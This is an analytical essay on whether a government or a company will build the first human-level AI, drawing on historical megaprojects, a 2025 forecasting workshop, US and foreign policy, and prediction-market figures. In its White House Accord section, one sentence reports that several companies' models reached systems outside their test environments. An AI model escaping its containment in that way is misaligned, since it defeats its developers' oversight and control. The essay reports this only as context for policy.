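A government could order two companies to work together, buy one of them or forbid both to continue, whereas OpenAI's Charter can commit only OpenAI to helping a rival. In a talk at Cambridge, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, Leung (2019) named the biggest governments and the biggest technology firms as the most likely developers of advanced AI. In 2026 the firms are building it but governments mostly are not, so a state can now be first only if it steps in before the firms finish.

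### Five roles for a government

A government can run its own laboratory, hire a company under contract, compel a company to do the work, nationalise one, or leave the work to companies and only regulate them. Who employs the researchers matters less than who makes the decisions. Private contractors built most of the hardware for the Apollo programme, but NASA decided what they should build, owned it and flew it.

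*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a 2025 forecasting workshop, counts a project as state-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and is free to use it as it likes. The project can still qualify if a company does all the daily work.

Regulation alone does not meet this test. If the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never does, and the company keeps the model, then the company has led the project. The same is true if the government ignores the training and then takes a copy of the model under some law. The state would then control a human-level AI soon after its completion, but a company would have built the first one.

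### The argument from state power

People who expected a state to come first often compared AI with nuclear weapons, which no company develops on its own account. Their argument runs:

Premise 1: The strategic value of human-level AI is plain to governments.

Premise 2: States can outspend any company.

Premise 3: States can seize private projects or forbid them.

Conclusion: A state will build the first human-level AI.

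All three premises concern what states know and could do, but the conclusion also requires a state to act early enough. A government has less reason to build what it can buy from a company, and most governments buy their computers and software this way.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Fifth Generation

The best-known precedents are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculated that each took about 0.4% of American output at its peak. In 2020, when they were writing, the same share came to about $80 billion a year. They compared this with other large projects:

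| Project | Approximate cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, scaled to the 2020 economy | $80 billion at the peak | 3.5 years |
| Apollo, scaled to the 2020 economy | $80 billion at the peak | 8 years |
| F-35 stealth fighter | $16 billion | 60 years |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion | 12 years |
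| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | $475 million | 10 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing | $100 million | 10 years |

Levin and Maas attributed the gap to urgency, since no government feared that a rival would find a new particle first. They thought AGI could attract funding on the scale of the atomic bomb project once policymakers understood what it would do.

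Money is not enough if the science is not ready. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its economic output on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes, that engineers could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas use "runway" for the period after such a division, when a hugely funded engineering project could finish the job within a few years. They treat Strategic Computing as a crash project that started before the runway, although it aimed at military systems.

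In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. It cost roughly $400 million. Fujitsu, Hitachi and other manufacturers lent researchers to a central institute, which produced working machines. But few people wanted them, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic offered little advantage. By 1992 the ministry was giving the project's software away.

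The managers of the Manhattan Project knew what a bomb had to do, so they could hedge by pursuing several ways of making the material for it. The Japanese planners committed to logic programming at the start, and the methods that later succeeded in AI came from elsewhere. A state that had launched a crash programme for human-level AI in 2005 would probably also have chosen the wrong method, because most experts then had little interest in neural networks.

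Human-level AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that it would have many customers. No company competed with the Manhattan Project for physicists, because a company could not have sold a bomb. As the route to human-level AI becomes clearer, a state could achieve more with a crash programme, but companies will also invest more.

Levin and Maas used this reasoning themselves in 2020. No AI laboratory had then secured even a few billion dollars a year, and they took this as a sign that the runway had not begun, since Silicon Valley would otherwise have been investing far more. By the same test, the runway has now begun, and companies were the first to invest on that scale.

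### Whether states can outspend the companies

Levin and Maas also thought that the private sector effectively could not afford an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That was reasonable in 2020 but is no longer true. At 0.4% of American output, which is now above $30 trillion a year, such a project would cost a little over $120 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet alone was spending on equipment and buildings at a rate of more than $200 billion a year.

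A state could spend much more. The American federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and at the height of the Second World War its military spending exceeded a third of national output. But Congress has to approve the money. The workshop's participants thought it might refuse in normal times and be far more willing to spend after a shock to national security.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that politicians would treat AI as that kind of emergency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he compares AI with climate change. American governments have refused to borrow trillions to address climate change and have tried to attract private money instead. Investors already want to fund AI, so a government has even less reason to replace them.

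Premise 2 would matter more if costs kept rising until no company could pay. Belfield extrapolated past trends to a training run of 10^29 calculations by 2030, in a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken his case. Kaplan's statement that a developer might stay at the frontier with runs of 10^26 calculations, a thousand times fewer, supports that objection.

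A large budget also doesn't quickly produce a good laboratory. Four of the workshop's eleven participants said that government laboratories were far behind the companies in computing and especially in talent. A government could hire a company instead, but it would then depend on one of the competitors it was supposed to outspend.

### Seizing or forbidding private work

A democracy can close a field to private business, as the United States did with nuclear energy. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on material for bombs and reactors, and companies could not own a reactor until a new law allowed it in 1954. This was fairly easy because hardly any private nuclear industry existed. An equivalent law for AI would take away the main business of some of the most valuable companies in the world.

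Nationalising those companies would be expensive or legally difficult. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for more than $2 trillion. A government that paid those prices would need about $3.4 trillion, which is roughly what it would spend in 28 years if it spent the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. If it paid less, the owners would sue. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to keep it working during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give it back in June. Truman had acted without Congress's approval. Congress could authorise a seizure, but Belfield expects strong political opposition. He also notes that technology companies make up about a third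 of the value of the S&P 500, so a seizure could damage millions of people's savings.

Compelling a company to do the work would be cheaper. The Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to fill government orders before any others, and the government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Belfield thinks it is better suited to prioritising orders than to directing a company's research. Two workshop participants said nobody needs to force companies to build human-level AI because they are already trying to.

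A government cannot seize researchers along with the computers. One participant warned that many might resign in protest, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that threatening to resign en masse can be effective.

A ban is easier to impose than a takeover, but a state that imposed one would be first only if it then built the AI itself, perhaps by hiring the researchers who lost their jobs, as a participant suggested. The ban also wouldn't apply in other countries. Premise 3 is therefore true mainly in emergencies, when courts, voters and employees might accept measures they would resist today.

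### Whether a state would notice in time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a sudden leap beyond human ability, and that powerful states might steal or sabotage projects abroad. He thought they would do this only if they saw the leap coming. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard in 2014, but he expected them to look harder once respected scientists believed that superintelligence could be near.

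He thought that agencies could track the few best-funded projects fairly easily, but that finding every small one would be harder because AI research needed little more than a personal computer. Politicians would have time to respond if the leap took decades, but if it took days, the contest might be over before anybody noticed.

Monitoring frontier AI research has become easier than Bostrom expected, because it now needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. President Trump says AI will eclipse the industrial revolution, according to Basu, and he has promised not to "stifle" it.

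Premise 1 therefore looks true, but it has not had the effect the argument depends on. American officials have concluded that because AI is valuable, they should help their companies go faster. Bostrom worried that states would fail to see what was coming, but so far they have seen much of it and chosen not to take over AI development.

Governments could still act too late, because companies keep their best models to themselves for months. Bostrom was also concerned mainly with the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it. A state could intervene in time to control that step even if a company had built human-level AI first.

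A state that builds its own system needs an earlier start than one that takes over somebody else's. If a company is T years from human-level AI and a government project would take S years, the government has to begin within

T − S years

The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. If the leading company is five years from human-level AI, a government that could work as quickly would have to start within eighteen months to finish first. If the company is three years away, a new government laboratory would be too late, and the government could finish first only by taking charge of work already under way at companies.

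### The 2025 forecasting workshop

The workshop is the most careful attempt to estimate how likely these possibilities are. Its organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, whose experience included the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI companies. They met online for three hours, made their own estimates, read one another's reasons, looked at historical data, talked and then revised their estimates, without having to agree.

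The organisers asked about a system they called AIR-10, which makes leading researchers ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing what teams achieve in one week with the new system and in ten weeks without recent AI. Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States would build the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimate the chance that a state-led project would build it.

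Their average estimate was 34%. The policy experts were at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and on average it ran from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five routes:

| Route | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
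| Contract with one company | 9% | Companies would gain money and legal protection | Congress may be slow to pay |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private work and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Politicians and the public oppose it |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might pull ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

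The two routes that rely on willing companies account for 23 of the 34 percentage points. The participants evidently thought that if the American government led a project, it would direct the existing industry rather than replace it.

They also put a 46% chance on the military or an intelligence agency controlling the state-led project if one came first. The Department of Defense has a large budget, and national security would be the most likely reason for the project. But the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and military control might shut out the many foreign researchers at the leading laboratories. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance that the first AIR-10 built in the United States would come from a project under military or intelligence control.

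Historical data suggested a higher figure than 34%. The organisers collected 35 American innovations and found that the state had led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of technologies used throughout the economy, and 23% of past AI systems. A simple statistical tool that gave these five groups equal weight put the chance for AIR-10 at 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing these data, most of them only slightly.

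The lists of megaprojects and AI systems probably don't support a firm prediction about the role of governments. The megaprojects were included because they cost more than 0.1% of national output, which until recently only a state would normally spend, so that list favours governments. The list of AI systems is a better guide to who has the researchers and machines now, but it can't do much to predict a sudden government takeover, which would be a break with the past.

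Human-level AI might come later than AIR-10, because a system could speed up research tenfold and still be a poor nurse-manager or negotiator. That would leave the government more time, though perhaps not much, since a company with AIR-10 could do ten years of research in one. Several participants thought officials would care more about such later milestones than about AIR-10.

The estimate also leaves out other countries. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first such system is American, and a 50% chance that a state would lead the project if it came from elsewhere. The chance that a state leads the project is then 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 37%. The result stays close to the American figure unless another country has a good chance of building the system first.

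The workshop had only eleven participants, and nobody has shown that such workshops predict events ten years ahead with much accuracy. The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, which suggests the disagreement came from deep differences in outlook. The 34% is best read as a sign that informed people take a state-led project seriously but don't expect one.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order for an effort he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), put the Department of Energy in charge of connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform. Researchers are to use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to run experiments automatically. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade,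 according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Doubling scientists' output is ambitious, but it does not require human-level AI. The funding is also on a different scale from the Manhattan Project's. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and followed large cuts to research grants. By July 2026 Genesis had become a $5 billion programme, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Anthropic spends that much on computing in about six weeks.

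Genesis also spreads its money across many projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 in the first year. The two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that one round of awards in October came to $159 million.

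Companies are supplying much of the AI for Genesis. In October, eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chip maker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, also found more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits among the teams that won the first 278 awards. The government paid companies to build what it wanted in the Manhattan Project, whereas in Genesis companies are partly paying for the government to use what they have built, which may win them customers.

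The closest example of a state building models is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the Department of Energy launched on 7 August 2026. DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a plan to work with companies, universities and the national laboratories to develop a series of open-weight models for science. The department could gain useful experience of training large models. But anyone will be able to download the results, and no government would plan to release a system it expected to give it a decisive military advantage.

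*Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department was already using AI agents across its laboratories by December. If a crisis persuaded the US government to lead a project, Genesis would provide a network of secure sites, existing agreements with the leading companies, and officials who know those companies. This makes a consortium somewhat easier to form, though nobody has proposed using Genesis for that.

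### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

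Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. It is weaker than regulation, which is itself the least demanding of a government's five roles. The internal teams and auditors report to a company's own directors, so the accord gives officials no power to start or stop a training run and no right to the finished model.

The timing makes this good evidence about American intentions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The government could have cited these incidents as a reason to take control, but Trump instead said that the companies should police themselves. The accord does mention possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start", so a worse accident could still bring a different response.

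Given Genesis and the accord, the chance of a state-led American project in the next two or three years is probably lower than the workshop's 34%. They are weaker evidence about the early 2030s, because there will have been at least one more presidential election by then.

### China and Europe

China's government has also left frontier models to companies, as far as is publicly known, but it supports them more directly than the US government does. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 the state and its banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of a national fund for the chip industry, and early in 2025 they set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. City governments have bought shares in the model developer Zhipu and given smaller firms vouchers for computing power. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors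 in 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund.

Premise 3 is stronger in China than in the United States. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to start, and no court overruled them. The Chinese state could therefore take charge of a promising AI project quickly. But this would make the state the first to build human-level AI only if a Chinese project was ahead, and American limits on the sale of advanced chips make it harder for Chinese companies to take the lead.

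European governments mainly provide computers. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the whole machine would take about four months to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations, and more than three years to complete one the size of GPT-6 Astra's. In practice, many research groups share the machine.

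The European Commission announced a larger plan in February 2025, with €20 billion for several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. One of these could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about nine months. That would narrow the gap between publicly funded computing and that of private companies, but the plan depends on private partners and is meant to serve Europe's companies and researchers. A start-up that trained a model there would decide what to build and keep the result.

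### Allied and international projects

Several governments could share the cost of a project that none would pay for alone. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which would carry out the largest training runs at shared, heavily guarded sites. He compares this with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to the national project on security and last on feasibility.

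The first six properties are reasons to want an allied project. Only feasibility is directly relevant to whether such a project is likely to build human-level AI first, and Belfield ranks private projects highest on feasibility.

Belfield argues that Washington might agree because its allies have things it needs. A Dutch company, ASML, makes essential machines for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. If Washington excluded these countries, they could threaten to pool their resources without it. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years on a research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

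He doubts that the threat is strong, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. The money would not be decisive either, because the European project would have had between €14 billion and €20 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing.

Belfield also lists drawbacks for the United States, which would have to consult its partners, share the benefits and trust more people with secrets. The last such joint project, the Manhattan Project, is a discouraging precedent for the partners. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

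Other critics worry about how rivals would react. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. Belfield had argued in 2024 that a rival would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because no single leader could secretly use it for a surprise attack. This seems right about a surprise attack, but a project that united all China's competitors might alarm it just as much. If China responded with sabotage, a single shared site would be an easier target than several companies' data centres.

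The companies would also have to cooperate. Belfield thinks they would join willingly only if they could still profit, and he expects a government would rather allow that than face years of lawsuits. The companies had little need for such a partnership in 2026, when Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars by listing its shares.

Belfield's plan starts with an agreement on a pilot project, increases investment according to the results, and brings in the remaining private projects only near the end. He expected institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. An allied project on that timetable could build human-level AI first only if the companies were still far from it when the pilot finished, or if governments had by then agreed to hold the companies back.

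## Project counts, expert surveys and forecasts

Of the sources discussed so far, only the 2025 workshop estimated how likely a particular kind of organisation is to be first. Researchers have also looked for numbers by polling people who study the subject, counting projects and collecting forecasts online. The results have changed a great deal since 2011, when companies, universities and the military came out roughly level in a small poll. By 2026, forecasters gave companies an almost 90% chance of being first.

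### The 2011 poll

On 16 January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, polled people at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The poll used the strict definition of human-level AI, which requires that a machine be able to take over nearly all mental work, and specifically mentioned scientific creativity and social skills.

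Respondents estimated how likely each type of organisation was to build human-level AI first. The form had boxes for industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". It had no box for non-profits, so anyone who expected the Singularity Institute to be first had to choose between "small independent group" and "other".

Industry, academia and the military were the most common answers, with no statistically significant differences between them. Small groups, open-source projects and other sources generally got lower estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their respondents thought a large organisation was more likely to succeed than a smaller project. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers did not differ significantly on the question.

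A poll this small could easily have missed a real preference for industry, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that respondents thought the three equally likely. If people's estimates for industry and academia varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then with 35 responses one average would have to exceed the other by about ten points for the difference to be statistically significant.

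They were also guessing about a distant event. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and only a 10% chance by 2028. They were unsure even about an event the following month, giving IBM's computer Watson a median 64.5% chance of beating two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which it did.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and some came in groups that probably shared the same views. But Sandberg and Bostrom asked the question directly, before any company had spent heavily on human-level AI. The poll is useful mainly as a record of how open the question looked to interested people a few months after Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind.

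According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, 21 attendees at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The attendees disagreed, and their answers cannot show who they expected to be first, because someone who thinks the military would be the most dangerous developer may also think it the least likely one.

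In answer to another, more relevant question, the attendees estimated that $100 billion of extra funding would bring various AI milestones forward by only a few years, though because of a typing error some of them were asked about $1 billion instead. All but four of the attendees were doing AI research. If money made so little difference, rich companies would have had only a small advantage, and the attendees had less reason than people do now to expect a company to build human-level AI first.

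### Counting projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list every active AGI project in the world in 2017 and again in 2020. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects active in 2020 by searching websites, research papers, conference proceedings and databases. It also looked for projects that the 2017 survey had missed.

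| Type of institution | 2017, original list | 2017, after the wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to more than the totals because a few projects belong to two types. In 2020 there were four of these, including OpenAI, which the researchers recorded as both a private company and a non-profit.

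Most of the increase in private companies between the original 2017 list and the 2020 list came from a better search. The original list had 11 companies. The wider search raised the 2017 figure to 32, and the following three years added seven more, bringing the total to 39. One of the new sources was Crunchbase, a database of businesses, so the search could be expected to find more companies.

The fall in academic projects from 21 to 15 is probably more real. It happened because several professors retired or moved to other work, and their projects stopped. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that the growth in companies might show that profit and research increasingly support each other, but they also thought it might just reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

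"Private" here means that a company has no shares on the stock market. Anthropic therefore changed type when it listed in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private. Listing doesn't show which company is ahead, so it makes more sense to count private and listed companies together. In 2020 they accounted for 45 of the 72 projects, or 63%.

The survey left out most of the work that led to today's best systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that did only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, unless their developers said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. So many people were working on deep learning that it would have dominated the list. They also noted that experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind were included because they stated the goal openly.

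The list therefore shows who said they were building AGI, and many of the same people would have been on a similar list in the mid-2000s. In 2020, Ben Goertzel led two of the projects, and Peter Voss and Richard Loosemore led one each. Cyc, Soar, ACT-R, Blue Brain and Jeff Hawkins's work at Numenta were all still active. The list could not include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and leads as of December 2026.

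A count also gives every project the same weight, even though the largest projects in the survey had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. If all 72 were equally likely to succeed, DeepMind would have had the same chance as a start-up with two employees.

Weighting the projects by size does not solve the problem. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. If each of these had 100 times the chance of each of the other 68, the four would together have about 85% of the total. Half of that would belong to Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, academic projects simulating brains, neither of which is now a serious contender. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that size might be a misleading guide to a project's capacity, which also depends on talent, funding, computing power, management and whether its technical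 approach works. Most of this information was not public.

The researchers who counted the projects found no public evidence of a large government project or of any military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Only nine projects had known military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Such a search would miss a secret project and can miss even ordinary start-ups. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public website until later. But the absence of a large, open government effort in 2020 fits what governments have done since.

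### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict future events and receive scores for accuracy. It combines their predictions into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) belongs to a set of questions, one for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Around the end of 2024 | Forecasters | Latest forecast | Forecasters |
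|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit corporation | 90% | 118 | 87% (mid-2026) | 129 |
| Government project | 10% | 90 | 11% (mid-2026) | 97 |
| Non-profit corporation | 10% | 71 | 8% (July 2025) | – |
| University | 4% | 92 | – | – |

The for-profit figure was 89% in about October 2025, with 125 forecasters, and has fallen only slightly since. Over the same period, the median date on Metaculus for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) moved nearly three years earlier, from October 2033 to November 2030, with about 1,900 people taking part by mid-2026.

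The forecast for governments did not fall, although an earlier date should favour whoever is ahead now and leave governments less time to start their own project. Perhaps forecasters also came to expect a stronger government response as AI improved, and the two changes cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that far fewer people answer the questions about organisations, and they may not revise their answers often.

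Metaculus also has a forecast for when someone will launch an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, if anyone does. In mid-2026 the median was February 2028, more than two and a half years before the expected date of the first general AI. Forecasters therefore seem to expect a huge project without expecting a government to build general AI first. They may expect the project to start too late, or to pay companies to do the work.

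The second possibility may also explain why participants in the 2025 workshop gave a state-led American project a 34% chance. They assigned 23 of those percentage points to contracts and consortia, in which companies would do much of the work. The remaining 11% is the same as the Metaculus figure. The match is partly luck, since the participants considered a different milestone and only American projects. But it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how to classify a company working under government direction.

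In December 2024, 69 Metaculus forecasters gave a nationalised organisation a 12% chance, slightly above the 10% forecast for a government project. A nationalised laboratory would presumably be a government project, so its chance should be no higher, but the difference is small and different people answered the two questions.

None of these forecasts has a track record, because nobody has yet built AGI. Metaculus can check how well its users predict elections or inflation, but its questions about AGI are scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2099. The forecasters may also share a point of view, since many are interested in the same charitable causes and read the same writers on AI. Even so, their answers are better evidence than the 2011 poll, because the forecasters could see who was training the best models.

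Almost all the organisations likely to build the first human-level AI are companies, but forecasts of which company will do so are much less certain. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), with 61 forecasters, gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2% between August and November 2025. Anthropic has since taken the lead on several tests.

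### Why the forecasts exceed 100%

Only one organisation can be first, barring a tie, so the chances should add up to 100%. The figures from around the end of 2024 add up to 114%. A related question has the same problem. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) had the following forecasts:

| Type of group | Forecast | Scaled to a total of 100% |
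|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 76% | 72% |
| Government | 15% | 14% |
| Non-profit | 5% | 5% |
| Open-source community | 5% | 5% |
| University | 4% | 4% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 106% | About 100% |

One technical reason is that the parts of a grouped question are independent, according to Metaculus's guide. Forecasters can answer some and ignore others, and the medians don't have to add up to 100%. Each median may be reasonable even if no single person holds that combination of views. Metaculus later introduced a multiple-choice format for questions with exactly one correct answer, which requires the probabilities in each forecast to total 100%.

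The mean forecasts, like the medians, add up to more than 100%. In December 2024, the means on Metaculus were 84.7% for a for-profit corporation and 18.0% for a non-profit, which total 102.7%. This excludes governments and the 5.5% mean for universities on a question by the user MaxR.

The other likely explanation is that some organisations belong to more than one type. If OpenAI won, a forecaster could argue that the for-profit and non-profit questions should both resolve as "yes". The answers of a forecaster who counted it twice should add up to 100% plus OpenAI's chance of winning. If every forecaster did this, the later forecast of 21.2% for OpenAI would imply a total of about 121%. The actual excess is between 6 and 14 points, so double-counting OpenAI could explain all of it even if only some forecasters did so. If so, scaling the figures down to 100% would be a mistake, because they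 would be correct for overlapping categories.

The means give this explanation some support. Non-profits had a mean of 18% but a median of only 10%, which suggests that a minority of forecasters gave them a very high chance, and OpenAI was by far the strongest candidate that could be called a non-profit. But most forecasters evidently treated OpenAI as a company, or the median for non-profits would have been closer to OpenAI's own chance of being first.

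### How to classify OpenAI

OpenAI is hard to classify because different reasonable tests give different answers.

| Test | Answer for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Who owns most of the shares? | Investors and employees |
| Who pays for the work? | Investors and customers |
| What is the operating business in law? | A for-profit public benefit corporation |

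Taylor wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit" when he announced its new structure in October 2025. A forecaster who accepts that description should move roughly 21 points from companies to non-profits, which would leave companies with less than 70%. That shift is larger than almost any change in the forecasts between 2024 and 2026.

The ownership test could even give a different answer over time without any change in control. The Foundation appoints the directors through a special share called Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. The Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Bracy campaigns for closer regulation of OpenAI, but the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) supports her on this,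 because under it the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds Class N stock.

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, users bet on whether OpenAI would escape control by a non-profit board before the end of 2025 (*OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?*). On the day OpenAI announced its new structure, one user thought the answer was probably "yes" but said the position was not yet clear. Another quoted the conditions published by Delaware News (2025), which leave the Foundation in control, and thought the answer was clearly "no". The user who had written the question agreed the next day that the non-profit was still in control, and the market probability of a "yes" was 7%.

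A better-designed question can avoid some of these disputes. Another Manifold market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, lists "OpenAI/Microsoft" as an option, so nobody has to decide whether OpenAI is a non-profit. In about November 2025, companies had a combined probability of about 91%: OpenAI and Microsoft had 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, xAI 10%, Meta 6% and other companies 10%. Governments had 9%, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers together had 0.7%.

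Under the market's rules, a joint project counts for the organisation that leads the research, even if somebody else pays. If a university built AGI with Google's money, the university would win. Government-funded work carried out mainly by a private company counts for the company. This is the market's biggest difference from the 2025 workshop, which could have called the same project state-led.

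### What would settle the question

The forecasts also depend on whether the question is about AGI or transformative AI. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave for-profit corporations a 90% chance of developing the first AGI, but 76% for transformative AI. They gave governments 11% for AGI and 15% for transformative AI. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the shift towards governments makes sense, because changing society requires using AI on a large scale and a government could help or hinder that.

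Suppose Anthropic trains a system in January that can do virtually all cognitive work but keeps it private. In March OpenAI demonstrates an equally capable system to the public, and a year later Google runs enough copies of its own to transform the economy. Anthropic would be first by the definition in the 2011 poll. OpenAI would be first by the rules of the Manifold market, because it was the first to reveal its system, and Google would have built the first transformative AI. If the US government had directed OpenAI's project under a contract and acquired the result, some people would say that the government was first.

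A public declaration would be easier to date but a poor test of ability. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* was to resolve as "yes" if a national government announced by 31 July 2026 that it, or an organisation in its country, had achieved AGI. Governments like to announce national successes, so the first to declare AGI might not have the best AI. The Manifold market has a more demanding standard. It requires an AI to match a median professional in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although a consensus among AI researchers would override that test.

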